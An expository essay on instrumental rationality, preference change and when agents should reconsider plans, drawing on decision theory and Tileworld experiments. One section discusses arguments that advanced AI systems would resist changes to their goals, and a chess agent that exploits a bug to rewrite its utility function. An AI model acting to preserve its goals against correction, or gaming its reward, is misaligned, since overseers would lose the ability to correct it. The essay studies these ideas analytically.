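# Pursuing goals and revising them: means-ends rationality and adaptive preferences in unpredictable environments

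## Two ways to close the gap between wants and results

An agent that fails to get what it wants can either act differently to get closer to its goals or change its goals to better match its results. The first response falls under means-ends rationality, or instrumental rationality, which means choosing the actions that best serve the agent's existing goals, given its beliefs. The second is adaptive preference formation, in which an agent forms or changes preferences in response to what it can get or has got. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have studied both, largely in separate literatures.

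A runner who has entered a marathon twelve weeks away gets a stress fracture in her shin. She can train in a pool instead and still aim to run the marathon. Or she can come to want something else. After enough mornings in the water, swimming might matter to her the way racing once did, and missing the marathon would no longer feel like a loss.

Schulz (2014), in *Niche construction, adaptive preferences, and the differences between fitness and utility*, illustrates both ways with someone thinking of buying a car. Economists normally assume that she picks the combination of car and remaining savings she ranks highest. But she could also come to prefer keeping her old car and all her savings, and she would then have what she wants. This second way has a bad reputation because of the fable in which a fox calls the grapes it cannot reach sour. Some philosophers therefore reserve the term "adaptive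 preferences" for suspect cases and use "character planning" when people deliberately shape their own desires. Schulz uses "adaptive preferences" for both, so the term leaves open whether a given change is rational.

### Preferences, utilities and means

The runner prefers finishing the marathon to missing it if she wants to finish more than she wants to miss it. Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, treat such preferences as mental states that help to cause choices. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices alone, a radical step that most economists did not take, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If preferences are only patterns of choice, a runner who stops racing shows a new pattern, and there is nothing more to ask. If they are mental states, we can ask whether she stopped because she wants something new or because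 she found a better way to get what she wanted all along.

Suppose her preferences are complete (of any two alternatives she prefers one or is indifferent) and transitive (if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C). Given these and some further conditions, a utility function can represent them: a numerical scale on which A stands above B exactly when she prefers A to B. Since actions rarely guarantee their outcomes, each action has an expected utility, the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable she thinks each outcome is if she takes that action:

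EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) × U(o)

Suppose the runner values finishing the marathon at 100, missing it with a healed leg at 0, and missing it with a worse fracture at −50. She thinks running through the pain would give her a 40 per cent chance of finishing and a 60 per cent chance of the worse fracture, while training in the pool would give her a 35 per cent chance of finishing and a 65 per cent chance of missing the race with a healed leg.

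EU(run) = 0.40 × 100 + 0.60 × (−50) = 10

EU(pool) = 0.35 × 100 + 0.65 × 0 = 35

She should choose the pool, even though running gives her slightly better odds of reaching the finish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls the view that an agent ought to maximise expected utility "the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality". The utilities represent only the ranking and the relative sizes of the gaps, so doubling every utility and adding 30 would change the two results to 50 and 100 but represent the same preferences.

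An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an intermediate goal as a step towards a final one. If the runner's final goal was to race the marathon, running eighty kilometres a week was an intermediate goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes several ways a means can relate to an end. Training helps to cause a finish, running the first ten kilometres is part of one, registering is a precondition, and strength exercises may prevent an injury that would stop the runner from finishing.

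The same entry describes a norm of coherence. Someone violates it if she intends an end, believes that she will achieve it only if she now intends a certain means, and does not intend that means. A runner is incoherent in this sense if she intends to race, believes she will manage it only if she now decides to start pool training this week, and makes no such decision. She can repair the fault by deciding to train in the pool or by giving up the race, and coherence alone does not favour either. Coherence also does not guarantee a good result. If she mistakes the fracture for muscle soreness and runs on it, her actions may fit her beliefs and goals and still ruin her leg.

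### Four changes that look alike

Some months later the runner has dropped out of the marathon and swims every morning. An observer would probably say her goals have changed. At least four different things could have happened.

She may have swapped one intermediate goal for another. She has given up her weekly eighty kilometres and now swims to keep her heart and lungs in shape for next year's race, but her final goal has not changed.

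She may instead have learned a fact about the world. Strohmaier and Messerli give the example of a person who is indifferent between two lottery tickets until she learns that the left one has won. She then prefers the left one, but she wanted a winning ticket all along. Similarly, if a second scan showed only inflammation, the runner might raise her estimate of her chance of finishing if she ran through the pain from 40 to 80 per cent. The expected utility of running would rise from 10 to 70, above that of the pool, though she would value the three outcomes exactly as before. A bad scan could likewise lower her estimate and lead her to drop out of the race.

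She may also have found out what she already liked. Before the injury she had never compared running with swimming, so her preferences were incomplete, and the weeks in the pool supplied the missing comparison. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) formalizes this kind of learning. The agent can receive results of tests on the external world and new comparisons for her own preference order. When she receives a new comparison, she moves to the smallest preference order that contains it and everything she had before, so the only other comparisons she adds are those the axioms require. The paper's theorems show that a Bayesian agent can handle both kinds of information by conditioning, the ordinary rule for updating probabilities. She does this by treating the possible ways of completing her preferences as something she is uncertain about, alongside the state of the world.

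The remaining possibility is that she has started or stopped wanting something for its own sake. Strohmaier and Messerli call this fundamental preference change, where a preference is fundamental if no other preference of the agent's justifies or grounds it. Information can trigger such a change without justifying it. They imagine an outgoing person who loses all taste for company after reading a letter with news of a death. She has learned a fact, but none of her earlier preferences, combined with that fact, made solitude the better choice.

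*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) lists causes of this kind of change, drawn from George Loewenstein and colleagues, including habit, satiation, maturation, conditioning and social influence. *A model of non-informational preference change* supplies a mechanism by representing each alternative as a point in a space of many dimensions, only some of which motivate the agent at a given time. If the runner stops caring about competition and starts caring about time outdoors, her ranking of races and sea swims can reverse even though she has learned nothing new about either.

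Some economists deny that fundamental preferences change. As Strohmaier and Messerli recount, George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that tastes are stable and the same for everybody, and that apparent changes have other causes. On this account, people who gave up the shoulder pads of the 1980s had wanted social distinction throughout, and shoulder pads stopped providing it. A theorist can nearly always build such an explanation, but only by supposing some hidden commodity that the person wanted all along, and these suppositions can become as arbitrary as the changes of taste they were meant to replace. One of the models in Bradley (2008), *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, explains every shift by new information, another adds changes in the agent's prior beliefs, and the most general one lets fundamental desires vary as well. The stable-taste view in effect assumes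 that the last model will never be needed. That assumption looks weak for drugs, puberty or pregnancy, where a physical cause acts on the brain that holds the preferences.

Only fundamental change, in which the runner's final goals change, challenges means-ends rationality. In the formula, a new training plan is a new choice of action, a. A scan changes the probabilities, P. When she discovers something about her own tastes, she learns more about her utility function, U. In all these cases U stays the same, and she can ask at every point whether she is serving it well. When her final goals change, a different function replaces U. The rule to maximise expected utility applies before and after that change, but it doesn't cover whether to make it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* notes that decision theory sets aside questions about which values are appropriate.

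In practice it can be very hard to tell which change has taken place. Experiments have repeatedly found that people come to like an option more after choosing it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a review of how preferences shift, reports that choosing has this effect most often when the initial preferences were weak or uncertain, and that it works through learning and inference. We would expect the same pattern if many of the subjects were discovering or deciding what they liked. So at least some of the laboratory evidence for changing preferences may be evidence of incomplete ones. Strohmaier and Messerli would still call it a preference change when an agent forms a preference where there was none, but this leaves the agent's existing preferences intact, so it poses much less of a problem for means-ends rationality.

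### Three kinds of unpredictability

The runner's difficulties began with something she did not foresee, and there is more than one way of not foreseeing.

The mildest kind is chance with known odds. If 35 per cent is the right figure for the pool, she cannot know whether she will race, but she knows everything else that bears on the decision. If she is among the 65 per cent who don't race, that is bad luck, not evidence that she chose badly or wanted the wrong thing.

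The choice is harder when the odds change over time. If p is her chance of finishing when she runs through the pain, the expected utility of running is 150p − 50, which exceeds the pool's 35 once p rises above about 0.57. As the bone heals, p rises, so a plan that was right in the first week can be wrong by the sixth. She has to keep checking the odds, which takes time and attention, but she doesn't have to change what she wants.

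The worst case is a world that her model misdescribes. Suppose that a hormonal disorder is thinning her bones and she has never considered this possibility. Her model contains one unknown, the chance that this fracture heals in time. She can adjust that figure after every run, and it may settle, but the model is misspecified. No value can make it true, because it leaves out the disorder that will decide her future as a runner. The paper *Preference Change*, by Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues, points out that most theories of rational action assume this problem away. They define all possible states and actions in advance and let preferences change only when beliefs do. When an unforeseen possibility comes to light, an agent may have to form preferences about something it had never ranked.

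The missing information can also be about the agent's own future tastes. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people cannot know what having a first child will be like for them until they have one, and that the experience may change what they care about most, so they cannot assign it a utility beforehand. Richard Pettigrew, also a philosopher, replies that they can estimate the utility from other people's experience. Strohmaier and Messerli give an example in which 40 per cent of parents put the value of having children at 2 and 60 per cent put it at 4, so a prospective parent can use 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.2. This turns an unknown into a risk with estimated odds, but the estimate is only as good as the sample. A prospective parent who turns out to be unlike everyone she asked will again have relied on a misspecified model, in this case a model of herself.

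### Three senses of "stable"

Whether changing its goals makes an agent more or less stable depends heavily on what "stable" means. Grimm and Wissel (1997), in *Babel, or the ecological stability discussions*, reviewed 163 definitions of 70 stability concepts in ecology and concluded that the general term was "so ambiguous as to be useless". They proposed replacing it with constancy (staying essentially unchanged), resilience (returning to a reference state after a disturbance) and persistence (continuing to exist through time). Holling (1973), in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, had already distinguished between asking whether a population exists at all and asking how constant its numbers are.

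Agents, like ecosystems, can be stable in different senses. A runner is stable in one sense if her goals stay constant and she still wants to race marathons in ten years. She is stable in another if her goals change but then settle. After an injury, she might be keen on swimming for a month, then cycling, then coaching, and stay with coaching. (This is only loosely like ecological resilience, since her goals settle somewhere new.) She is stable in a third sense if she can still make plans and carry them out, whatever her goals are.

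Keeping the same goals and staying able to pursue one's goals are separate things, and a person can do either without the other. A runner who will not give up the marathon, and who races on a fracture until she can barely walk, has constant goals but is losing the ability to pursue any of them. Someone else may take up a new passion every spring for forty years and manage very well. If stability meant constant goals, any revision would count as instability by definition, and there would be nothing to investigate. The interesting claims are that revision helps goals to settle, or that it keeps an agent functioning when its expectations turn out to be wrong.

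### Yardsticks for a change of goals

Suppose the runner rated racing at 100 and swimming at 40 before the injury, and now rates racing at 20 and swimming at 90. She can no longer race, so she swims. Her rating of swimming has risen from 40 to 90, but this may not mean that changing her goals made her that much better off.

Schulz explains why that sentence has no meaning in the standard theory. Each utility function represents one set of preferences on an arbitrary scale. The later numbers would represent the later preferences just as well if they were all multiplied or divided by ten, which would put swimming at 900 or at 9. Nothing in the theory ties the later scale to the earlier one, so comparing them requires an added rule. A simple rule gives the least preferred option 0 and the most preferred option 1 in both functions. This is reasonable if the person sees about as much difference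 between best and worst as she used to, but not if her whole view of what is at stake has shifted. The rule also has the awkward consequence that an agent that learns to give the top rank to whatever it already has will always score 1.

One can avoid the comparison by judging the change only by the old goals. Strohmaier and Messerli report that the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs holds this view: an agent should maximise expected utility by its current beliefs and utilities, even if this thwarts a future self who wants the opposite. By this standard, a change of final goals is usually a loss, unless the new goal happens to promote the old one.

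Judging by the new goals has the opposite bias, since almost any change looks good to the person who has undergone it. Sometimes the new goals are still the right standard. *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024) models an agent who gathers information before deciding, and whose preferences may change in between. When illness or parenthood causes the change, the paper treats the later utility function as the more appropriate one. That choice is much less obvious when the cause is a lapse into temptation. What the agent wants to want does not settle the matter, because those higher-order preferences can change too.

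A decision can take into account the goals of both the earlier and the later self. A strict version requires the two selves to agree. The criterion of "unambiguous desirability" in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* draws on a similar idea in game theory, the test of whether any party to a deal would rather leave it. Pettigrew prefers a weighted average. Strohmaier and Messerli illustrate it with Anne, who must choose between settling down with a child and a life of travel. Her past, present and future selves value settling down at 2, 1 and 2 and travelling at 1, 2 and 1. With weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, travelling wins by 1.6 to 1.4. If the future weight is split equally between that future self and another possible one who would value settling down at 5, settling down rises to 1.85 and wins. The result therefore depends heavily on which possible selves Anne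 includes and how much weight each gets. Averaging also assumes the common scale that Schulz finds missing.

The last option is an outside measure, such as health, income or survival, that does not depend on what the agent wants at any time. Biologists use fitness, roughly an organism's expected number of offspring. When prairie dogs dig tunnels to escape temperature swings, they change which traits are advantageous, but a biologist can still compare their fitness before and after because fitness measures the same thing throughout. Such a measure is stable, but it may have little to do with what the agent cares about. Schulz gives the example of a person considering staying with a current partner. Even if coming to prefer that partner over all others raised the person's expected number of children, that would not show that the change served anything the person wanted.

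## The case for keeping final goals fixed

An agent that judges every option by its present goals will usually resist a change to its final goals. Its later actions will serve the goals it has then, and if those goals are different, its actions will probably serve its present goals worse.

Suppose an agent values only A. It has ten units of effort, and each unit produces one unit of A or one unit of B, depending on what it works on. Somebody offers to make it value only B. If it refuses, it will put all ten units into A. If it accepts, its later self will put all ten into B. Measured in A, the only thing it cares about when it decides, the options come out like this:

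U(refuse) = 10

U(accept) = 0

The later self would be content with its ten units of B, but the agent should give that contentment no weight in its decision. It should even spend effort to stop the change. If the change is otherwise certain and resisting it takes three units of effort, resisting leaves seven units of A instead of none. If the chance of the change is only 20 per cent, doing nothing yields eight units of A on average, so resisting is worth up to two units of effort. If the agent accepted a milder offer, to value A and B equally and split the effort between them, it would still lose five units of A.

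None of this shows that A is a better goal than B. An agent that valued only B would reject the opposite offer for the same reason, and the reasoning applies to foolish goals as well as sensible ones. It also doesn't show that changing one's mind is irrational in itself. Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, points out that standard decision theory does not usually condemn changing preferences. David Hume held that it is not irrational to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger. If neither of two preferences is irrational, it is hard to see why switching from one to the other should be. The case for fixed goals therefore has to rest on what the agent loses by changing them.

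Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems will tend to preserve their goals unless their designers counteract the tendency. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess robot that resists being made to value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proved that an agent that modifies itself only for a strict gain in expected value will not change its utility function. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, found that this result depends on how the agent evaluates its future. In one example, a chess-playing agent discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. If it scores the future by the function it will have by then, it has every reason to use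 the bug and stop caring about chess. An agent can also go wrong if it ignores how a modification will alter its later behaviour. The paper concludes that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of modifications and judges the future by its current utility function. These results concern idealised agents that maximise a given function, and they do not establish whether any actual system resembles such agents.

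### Ulysses and the spendthrift

People's goals more often change gradually than through an offer to replace them, and people may or may not foresee the change. The economist Robert Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, studied a person who plans how to spread a fixed stock of consumption over time and weights each date by how far off it is. As the dates draw nearer, their weights shift, so the plan that was best yesterday may no longer be best today, even though nothing unexpected has happened.

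Suppose a person gives a pleasure today a weight of 1, a pleasure tomorrow 0.5 and a pleasure the day after 0.4. She can have a pleasure worth 10 tomorrow or one worth 15 the day after. Today she prefers to wait for the larger one, because 0.4 × 15 = 6 is more than 0.5 × 10 = 5. Tomorrow she will prefer the smaller one, because 10 is more than 0.5 × 15 = 7.5. Strotz proved that plans are safe from this kind of reversal only if the weights fall at a constant rate, as in 1, 0.8, 0.64. With those weights she prefers to wait on both days, because the larger pleasure is worth 9.6 against 8 today and 12 against 10 tomorrow.

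A naive chooser picks the plan that looks best now and doesn't notice that she will abandon it. Strotz calls her a spendthrift. A sophisticated chooser foresees this and either precommits, by removing the later option or attaching a penalty to it, or plans consistently, by choosing the best plan among those she will actually carry out.

Strotz opens the paper with the lines from the *Odyssey* in which Ulysses asks his crew to tie him up and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. Suppose he values hearing the Sirens and getting home at 10, getting home with wax in his own ears at 8, and shipwreck at 0. If he is naive, he leaves his ears open and plans to sail past, but when he hears the song he wants only to get closer, and he ends up with 0. If he plans consistently, he foresees that he wouldn't sail on after hearing the song, so he blocks his ears and gets 8. If he has himself tied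 to the mast, he gets 10, less some discomfort. In effect he does what the agent that valued A did when it spent effort to stop a later self from serving other goals, although the ropes only stop him from acting on the new desire, not from having it.

Precommitment works so well here that Strotz wonders why people don't use it more. He answers that they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, and will give something up to keep their options open. The ropes that hold Ulysses to the mast as he passes the Sirens would also hold him there if the ship caught fire. He would then need to drop the plan, but not the goal of getting home.

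The goal-preservation argument also leaves open whose goals should count. While the song lasts, Ulysses sincerely wants his crew to untie him, and an argument about what the earlier Ulysses had reason to do gives him no reason to accept it. Strotz writes that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals", and doubts that respect for a person's own choices can settle which of them should decide.

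### Paying twenty-five dollars to stand still

In the A and B example, the agent is worse off only by its old goals, since it has done very well by its new ones. But a sequence of trades can leave an agent worse off by both. Thoma describes a tenant who starts in apartment A and deals with a rental agency.

| Trade | Her ranking at the time, best first | What she has afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A for B | C, B, A, A less $25 | B |
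| B for C | C, B, A, A less $25 | C |
| C for A, with a $25 fee | A, A less $25, C, B | A less $25 |

She is back where she began and $25 poorer. Both rankings put A above A less $25, so she has lost by both her earlier and her later preferences. Each ranking is also transitive, unlike the preferences in decision theory's usual "money pump", which exploits someone who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C all at once. The tenant loses because her ranking changed between the second trade and the third. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes a more general danger, that even someone who knows the consequences of every option can make a series of decisions that serves her large-scale, ongoing concerns very badly.

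This example is a much stronger argument against preferences that keep changing than against a lasting revision of one's goals. If she foresees the third trade, she can turn down an earlier one and keep her money. The agency, meanwhile, needs to predict her change of taste or be lucky. If her new ranking lasts, the agency can't charge her again, because she already has the apartment she likes best. Someone whose preferences change once and then settle pays for one round trip at most, while someone whose preferences keep changing can pay repeatedly. Even the single fee may not be a mistake. If she lived in B and C for two years each and enjoyed them, $25 was a low price for moving back.

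### Who has reason to be steady

Decision theorists have used losses of this kind to defend their core rules. On the orthodox view, a rational agent has complete and transitive preferences and chooses what she most prefers. Under uncertainty, her preferences must also be separable, which means roughly that her ranking of two prospects does not depend on what happens in states of the world outside them. The usual defence is that anyone who violates transitivity or separability risks a sure loss.

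Thoma argues that this defence shifts between two ideas of doing well. On the first, an agent does well by satisfying her preferences over whole outcomes, such as apartments. Choosing what she prefers then makes good sense, but Thoma argues that the money-pump argument fails by this standard. On the second, she does well by satisfying her more basic desires, such as those for money, light and a short journey to work. By this standard the tenant has clearly gone wrong, since she has lost $25 for nothing. But basic desires often conflict, and they may fit several rankings of the apartments equally well, in which case they don't require her to pick one ranking and stay with it.

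Someone with circular preferences could avoid the loss by settling on one transitive ranking, but she could also keep those preferences and adjust them at the right moment. Thoma's example is the philosopher Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, who wears a device that causes pain. Each step up the dial brings more money and a barely noticeable increase in pain, so she prefers every setting to the one below it, yet she would rather be at setting 1 than at setting 1,000. When someone offers her the whole series of steps, she can refuse to go from 300 to 301 while still preferring 302 to 300. If she adopted a fixed ranking with 300 above 301, she would have to refuse that step even when it was the only one on offer, which seems needlessly strict.

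Thoma concludes that the core requirements of orthodox decision theory apply only to agents who want their dispositions to choose to be stable over time and across contexts. This desire is understandable, since many people like to have settled how they trade off competing desires. But instrumental rationality doesn't determine which desires a person should have, so it can't require this one.

Thoma's argument shows that fear of exploitation alone gives an agent no general reason to be steady, because well-timed changes also protect her. But the argument is about steadiness in choices among apartments or dial settings, and the basic desires behind those choices can stay the same throughout. It therefore doesn't show that changing final goals is harmless.

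Thoma considers the reply that people often don't know which offers are coming and forget which ones they have had, so someone who relies on adjusting at the right moment may end up with a loss. Thoma sets this reply aside because that part of the argument assumes certainty about future choices. When future choices are uncertain, though, it looks like a strong practical reason for steadiness. So although unpredictability makes the ropes more dangerous for Ulysses, it also makes a settled ranking more useful for the tenant.

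### What the argument takes for granted

The agent that valued only A rejected the offer by 10 to 0. This result assumes that the agent has an adequate model of the world and complete preferences, that the change itself brings no benefit, and that the agent does not currently want to be open to change.

**An adequate model.** The agent has to predict correctly what follows from keeping its goals and from changing them. In *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, Hammond (2026) shows that an agent who maximises expected utility can meet disaster if its model leaves out a significant possibility. Hammond illustrates this with the story of Ulysses and the Sirens, which economists have usually read as one about changing tastes. In the *Odyssey*, the enchantress Circe warns Ulysses about the Sirens. Without her warning, he would not have accounted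 for them, and keeping his goals fixed would not have helped him.

Hammond's remedy is a procedure that the agent repeats after each decision. The agent discards the possibilities that the decision has closed off, adds any new ones it has noticed, and works out the best next step in the enlarged model. It can't follow every branch to the end, so where it stops it estimates how well things will go from there, much as a chess program scores a position it can't play out. Hammond also describes an agency considering whether to deepen a village well. The agency starts with the drilling costs and the effects on local prices, and may then realise that the deeper well could lower the water table under neighbouring villages.

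The agency needs a better model, but nothing in the example suggests that it needs different final goals. A bad model is therefore not in itself a reason to change what one wants. With a bad model, though, keeping a goal is no longer guaranteed to be the best way to achieve it. An agent may get more of what it originally valued after its values change, if the new values happen to lead it to avoid the model's mistake. It may also confuse an estimate with a goal. If the agency came to want as much water as possible from that well for its own sake, and then resisted revising that goal, it would be protecting a guess about what is good for the village.

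**Complete preferences.** The goal-preservation argument gives an agent a reason to protect only the comparisons it has already made. If an agent values A above everything else but has never compared B with C, the argument gives it no reason to refuse a change that would make it prefer B to C, because the change threatens nothing it cares about. Thoma notes that several philosophers think complete preferences are too much to ask for when there are many outcomes, and require only that a person could fill the gaps coherently. An agent that keeps enlarging its model, as Hammond recommends, will keep encountering outcomes it has never ranked.

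Gaps of this kind are also risky. If the tenant can't rank B against A or against A less $25, she may reasonably swap A for B and later swap B for A less $25. She has then lost $25 without choosing anything she liked less than what she had. To avoid this, she has to remember what she gave up or stick to a comparison once she has made it. She is free to rank the options either way, but she has some reason not to keep changing the ranking.

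**No benefit from the change itself.** Suppose somebody offers the agent 15 units of A immediately if it will then value only B. Refusing would yield 10 units of A, so it should accept. Or suppose somebody threatens to destroy the agent unless it agrees to value A and B equally. Accepting would yield 5 units of A and refusing would yield none, so it should accept again. In both cases, the agent gives up all or half of its final goal because doing so produces more A. *rational agents have universal drives* lists exceptions like these, including payment and the threat of destruction, and calls them rare and artificial.

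Such cases may be less rare among people. Strotz supposes that most of us are born giving too much weight to the near future, and that parents and society teach us to plan as if the weight we give to later times fell at a constant rate. Sometimes the teaching changes the tastes themselves. Someone might prefer 15 the day after tomorrow to 10 tomorrow, but expect to prefer the 10 once tomorrow comes. She would gladly change her tastes now to prevent that reversal.

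But she has to be able to make the change. *Rationality, preference satisfaction and anomalous intentions* (2021) defends rational choice theory against the charge that it is self-defeating. It distinguishes ideal agents, who can form and revise intentions instantly and at no cost, from real people, who have limited control over their intentions. Final goals are probably harder to control than intentions. A person who agreed to stop caring about A in return for payment might well find the next morning that she still cared about it.

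**No present wish to be open to change.** The agent that values only A is indifferent to what sort of agent it becomes, but many people want parenthood, grief, or a good argument to be able to change them.

An agent that also cares whether its later self gets what it wants would still refuse the original offer. Its later self would be equally satisfied either way, so if the agent gives that satisfaction a weight w, refusing is worth 10 + 10w and accepting is worth 10w. It would accept only if the new goal were easier to satisfy. If ten units of effort produced 30 units of B, for example, accepting would be worth 30w, which is more than 10 + 10w when w exceeds 0.5. But this calculation requires a common scale for earlier and later goals, which the standard theory lacks, and an agent that followed it would adopt whichever goal was easiest to satisfy.

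Suppose instead that the agent values being open to change by experience as much as v units of A, and that there is a 20 per cent chance that experience will change its goal from A to B. If it can guard its goals without giving up any A, doing so gets it 10. Staying open gets it 8 + v, so it should stay open whenever v is greater than 2. It can still reject the stranger's offer to rewire it, since that isn't the kind of change it wanted to be open to. In staying open, it would be choosing strictly by its present goals, without considering what its later self will think. Means-ends rationality requires neither this wish for openness nor Thoma's wish for steadiness, and an agent may have some of both.

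## When to reconsider a plan in a changing world

An agent whose final goals never change still has to decide how often to rethink its plans for reaching them. Ulysses should drop his plan to stay tied to the mast if the ship catches fire, and the injured runner should drop her pool training if a scan shows the bone has healed. But if they kept asking whether their current plan was still the best, they would have no time to carry it out.

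The formula for expected utility compares actions as though comparing them took no time. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, point out that real agents, whether humans or robots, need time to work out which action is best. The longer they deliberate, the more likely the world is to change in ways that undermine their starting assumptions.

Suppose the runner can review her whole training plan, but the time and worry would lower her utility by 2 points. If she has a 10 per cent chance of finding a plan that is 10 points better, the average gain is only 1 point, so the review isn't worthwhile. If the chance is 50 per cent, the average gain is 5 points and the review is worthwhile. But she can't know these figures accurately without doing much of the review, so she needs a quick, easy way to guess when to do one.

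### How plans filter options

The philosopher Bratman holds that a rational agent is committed to doing what it plans. Someone who plans to attend a meeting this afternoon works out how to get there, ignores options that would make her miss it, and plans the rest of her day assuming she will be there. She doesn't keep weighing the meeting against everything else she could do.

Plans can save effort in this way only if they are fairly stable. They should also be partial, because an agent can't foresee the details. Someone can decide to buy a book and leave the route and the method of payment for later. Leaving these details open also prevents needless conflicts between plans. If she plans to spend all her cash on lunch, she can't also plan to pay cash for the book, but she can still plan to buy it.

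Bratman and colleagues turned this account into a design for an artificial agent. One component generates ways to complete the agent's existing plans, and another generates new options when the environment changes. A filter then checks whether each option is compatible with the agent's plans. The agent considers the compatible options, weighing them against any competitors, and normally ignores the rest.

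An agent that always ignored options that conflict with its plans would be stuck with plans it had made without relevant information. The design therefore includes a filter override, a set of conditions under which the agent considers a conflicting option anyway. When an option meets one of these conditions, the agent suspends the conflicting part of its plan and compares the two.

The override only reopens the question of whether to keep the plan. In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, Cariani distinguishes reconsidering a plan from revising it. Someone who has booked a trip to New York to see a Broadway musical might hear that a favourite artist is about to play near Washington. She may reconsider and still go to New York. If she chooses the concert, she also has to revise whatever depended on the old plan, such as the hotel booking.

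The filter and the override have to take much less effort than deliberation, or the agent might as well deliberate about everything. As Cariani notes, this means the override can't perfectly predict what the agent would decide. If it reopened a question only when the agent was going to change its mind, the agent could skip deliberation and take the new option. Any workable override will sometimes prompt needless deliberation and sometimes miss a worthwhile change of plan.

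### A repair robot's mistakes

Bratman and colleagues illustrate both kinds of mistake with Rosie, an imaginary robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets out to fix a faulty screen and brings a new picture tube, expecting to replace the old one.

| What Rosie finds | What Rosie does | Was that the right policy here? |
|---|---|---|
| The contrast is turned off | Reconsiders and turns it up | Yes, this is far cheaper than a new tube |
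| The old tube is repairable | Reconsiders and repairs it | No, repair is slightly better but the decision took too long |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Reconsiders and replaces it as planned | No, the thinking changed nothing |
| There is a spare tube on site, worse than the one Rosie brought | Carries on | Yes |
| The spare is slightly better, and comparing the two would be easy | Carries on | No, a quick comparison would have paid |
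| The spare is slightly better, but comparing the two would displace important work | Carries on | Yes |

In the last case, Rosie installs the inferior tube but would have chosen the other one after thinking about it. Carrying on is still right, because the improvement is worth less than the time needed to discover it.

No override can get every such case right. If tubes are very expensive, Rosie should probably reconsider whenever another way to fix the screen turns up, and accept some wasted time. If the tubes are all much alike, it should ignore spares and accept that it will sometimes miss a better one. Making the override less sensitive reduces wasted deliberation but increases missed opportunities. Bratman and colleagues suggest that an agent might eventually adjust the sensitivity when it notices too much of either.

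It therefore makes more sense to judge a policy over many cases than to judge each decision separately. Bratman says something similar about people, who mostly reconsider out of habit, without first deliberating about whether to. On Bratman's view, reconsidering or not reconsidering is rational if it comes from a habit that is reasonable to have.

### A grid of appearing and disappearing holes

Pollack and Ringuette (1990), in *Introducing the Tileworld*, built a simulated world for testing policies on when to reconsider a plan. An agent moves around a grid, avoiding obstacles and pushing tiles into holes, and earns points for each hole it fills. Holes and tiles appear and disappear at rates the experimenter controls, so a hole may vanish while the agent is heading for it, or a better one may open nearby.

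Cariani describes how Pollack and Ringuette implemented the override. The agent reconsiders if a new hole is worth more than its current target by over v points, where the experimenter chooses v. When it does deliberate, it can use a more careful estimate:

likely value = score ÷ (distance from agent to hole + 2 × total distance from hole to the tiles it needs)

Suppose the agent is heading for a hole worth 60 points. The hole is 4 steps away and needs one tile, which lies 3 steps from the hole, so its likely value is 60 ÷ (4 + 6) = 6. If v is 20, a new hole worth 90 points triggers the override. But if that hole is 12 steps away and its tile lies 9 steps from it, its likely value is 90 ÷ (12 + 18) = 3, so the agent gains nothing by stopping to think.

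A new hole worth 50 points doesn't trigger the override. But if the hole is 1 step from the agent and 2 steps from its tile, its likely value is 50 ÷ (1 + 4) = 10, and the agent has missed a better target. Lowering v to −15 would trigger the override for this hole, but the agent would then stop to consider every new hole worth more than 45 points.

### Bold and cautious agents

In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) used a simplified Tileworld to compare agents that reconsider their plans at different intervals. A bold agent finishes its current plan before reconsidering, a cautious agent reconsiders at every tick, and a third type reconsiders after a fixed number of ticks. Cariani prefers "stubborn" to "bold", since changing one's plans can also be bold. According to his summary of the results, bold agents did best in slowly changing worlds, where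 they didn't waste time reconsidering, and cautious agents did best in worlds that changed very fast.

The time planning takes affects this result. In *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, Schut and Wooldridge (2001) tested this in a Tileworld where the agent scored by reaching holes. A new hole appeared every 60 to 240 time steps and had a life expectancy of 240 to 960. They made each new plan take 0, 1, 2 or 4 time steps, and varied the world's rate of change, relative to the agent's speed, from 1 to 80. They ran 25 trials of 15,000 steps and measured effectiveness, the agent's score as a share of the highest possible score.

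When planning took no time, the bold agent did better until the rate of change reached about 28, and the cautious agent did better above that. It is a little surprising that the bold agent ever did better, since replanning didn't delay the cautious one. One possible reason is that the agents always chose the nearest hole, so a cautious agent could keep turning aside for new holes while the one it had been heading for disappeared.

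As planning took longer, the cautious agent's performance fell the most. If a plan takes four time steps and a move takes one, an agent that replans before every move spends 80 per cent of its time planning. A bold agent that plans once for a ten-move trip spends 4 of its 14 time steps planning, or about 29 per cent.

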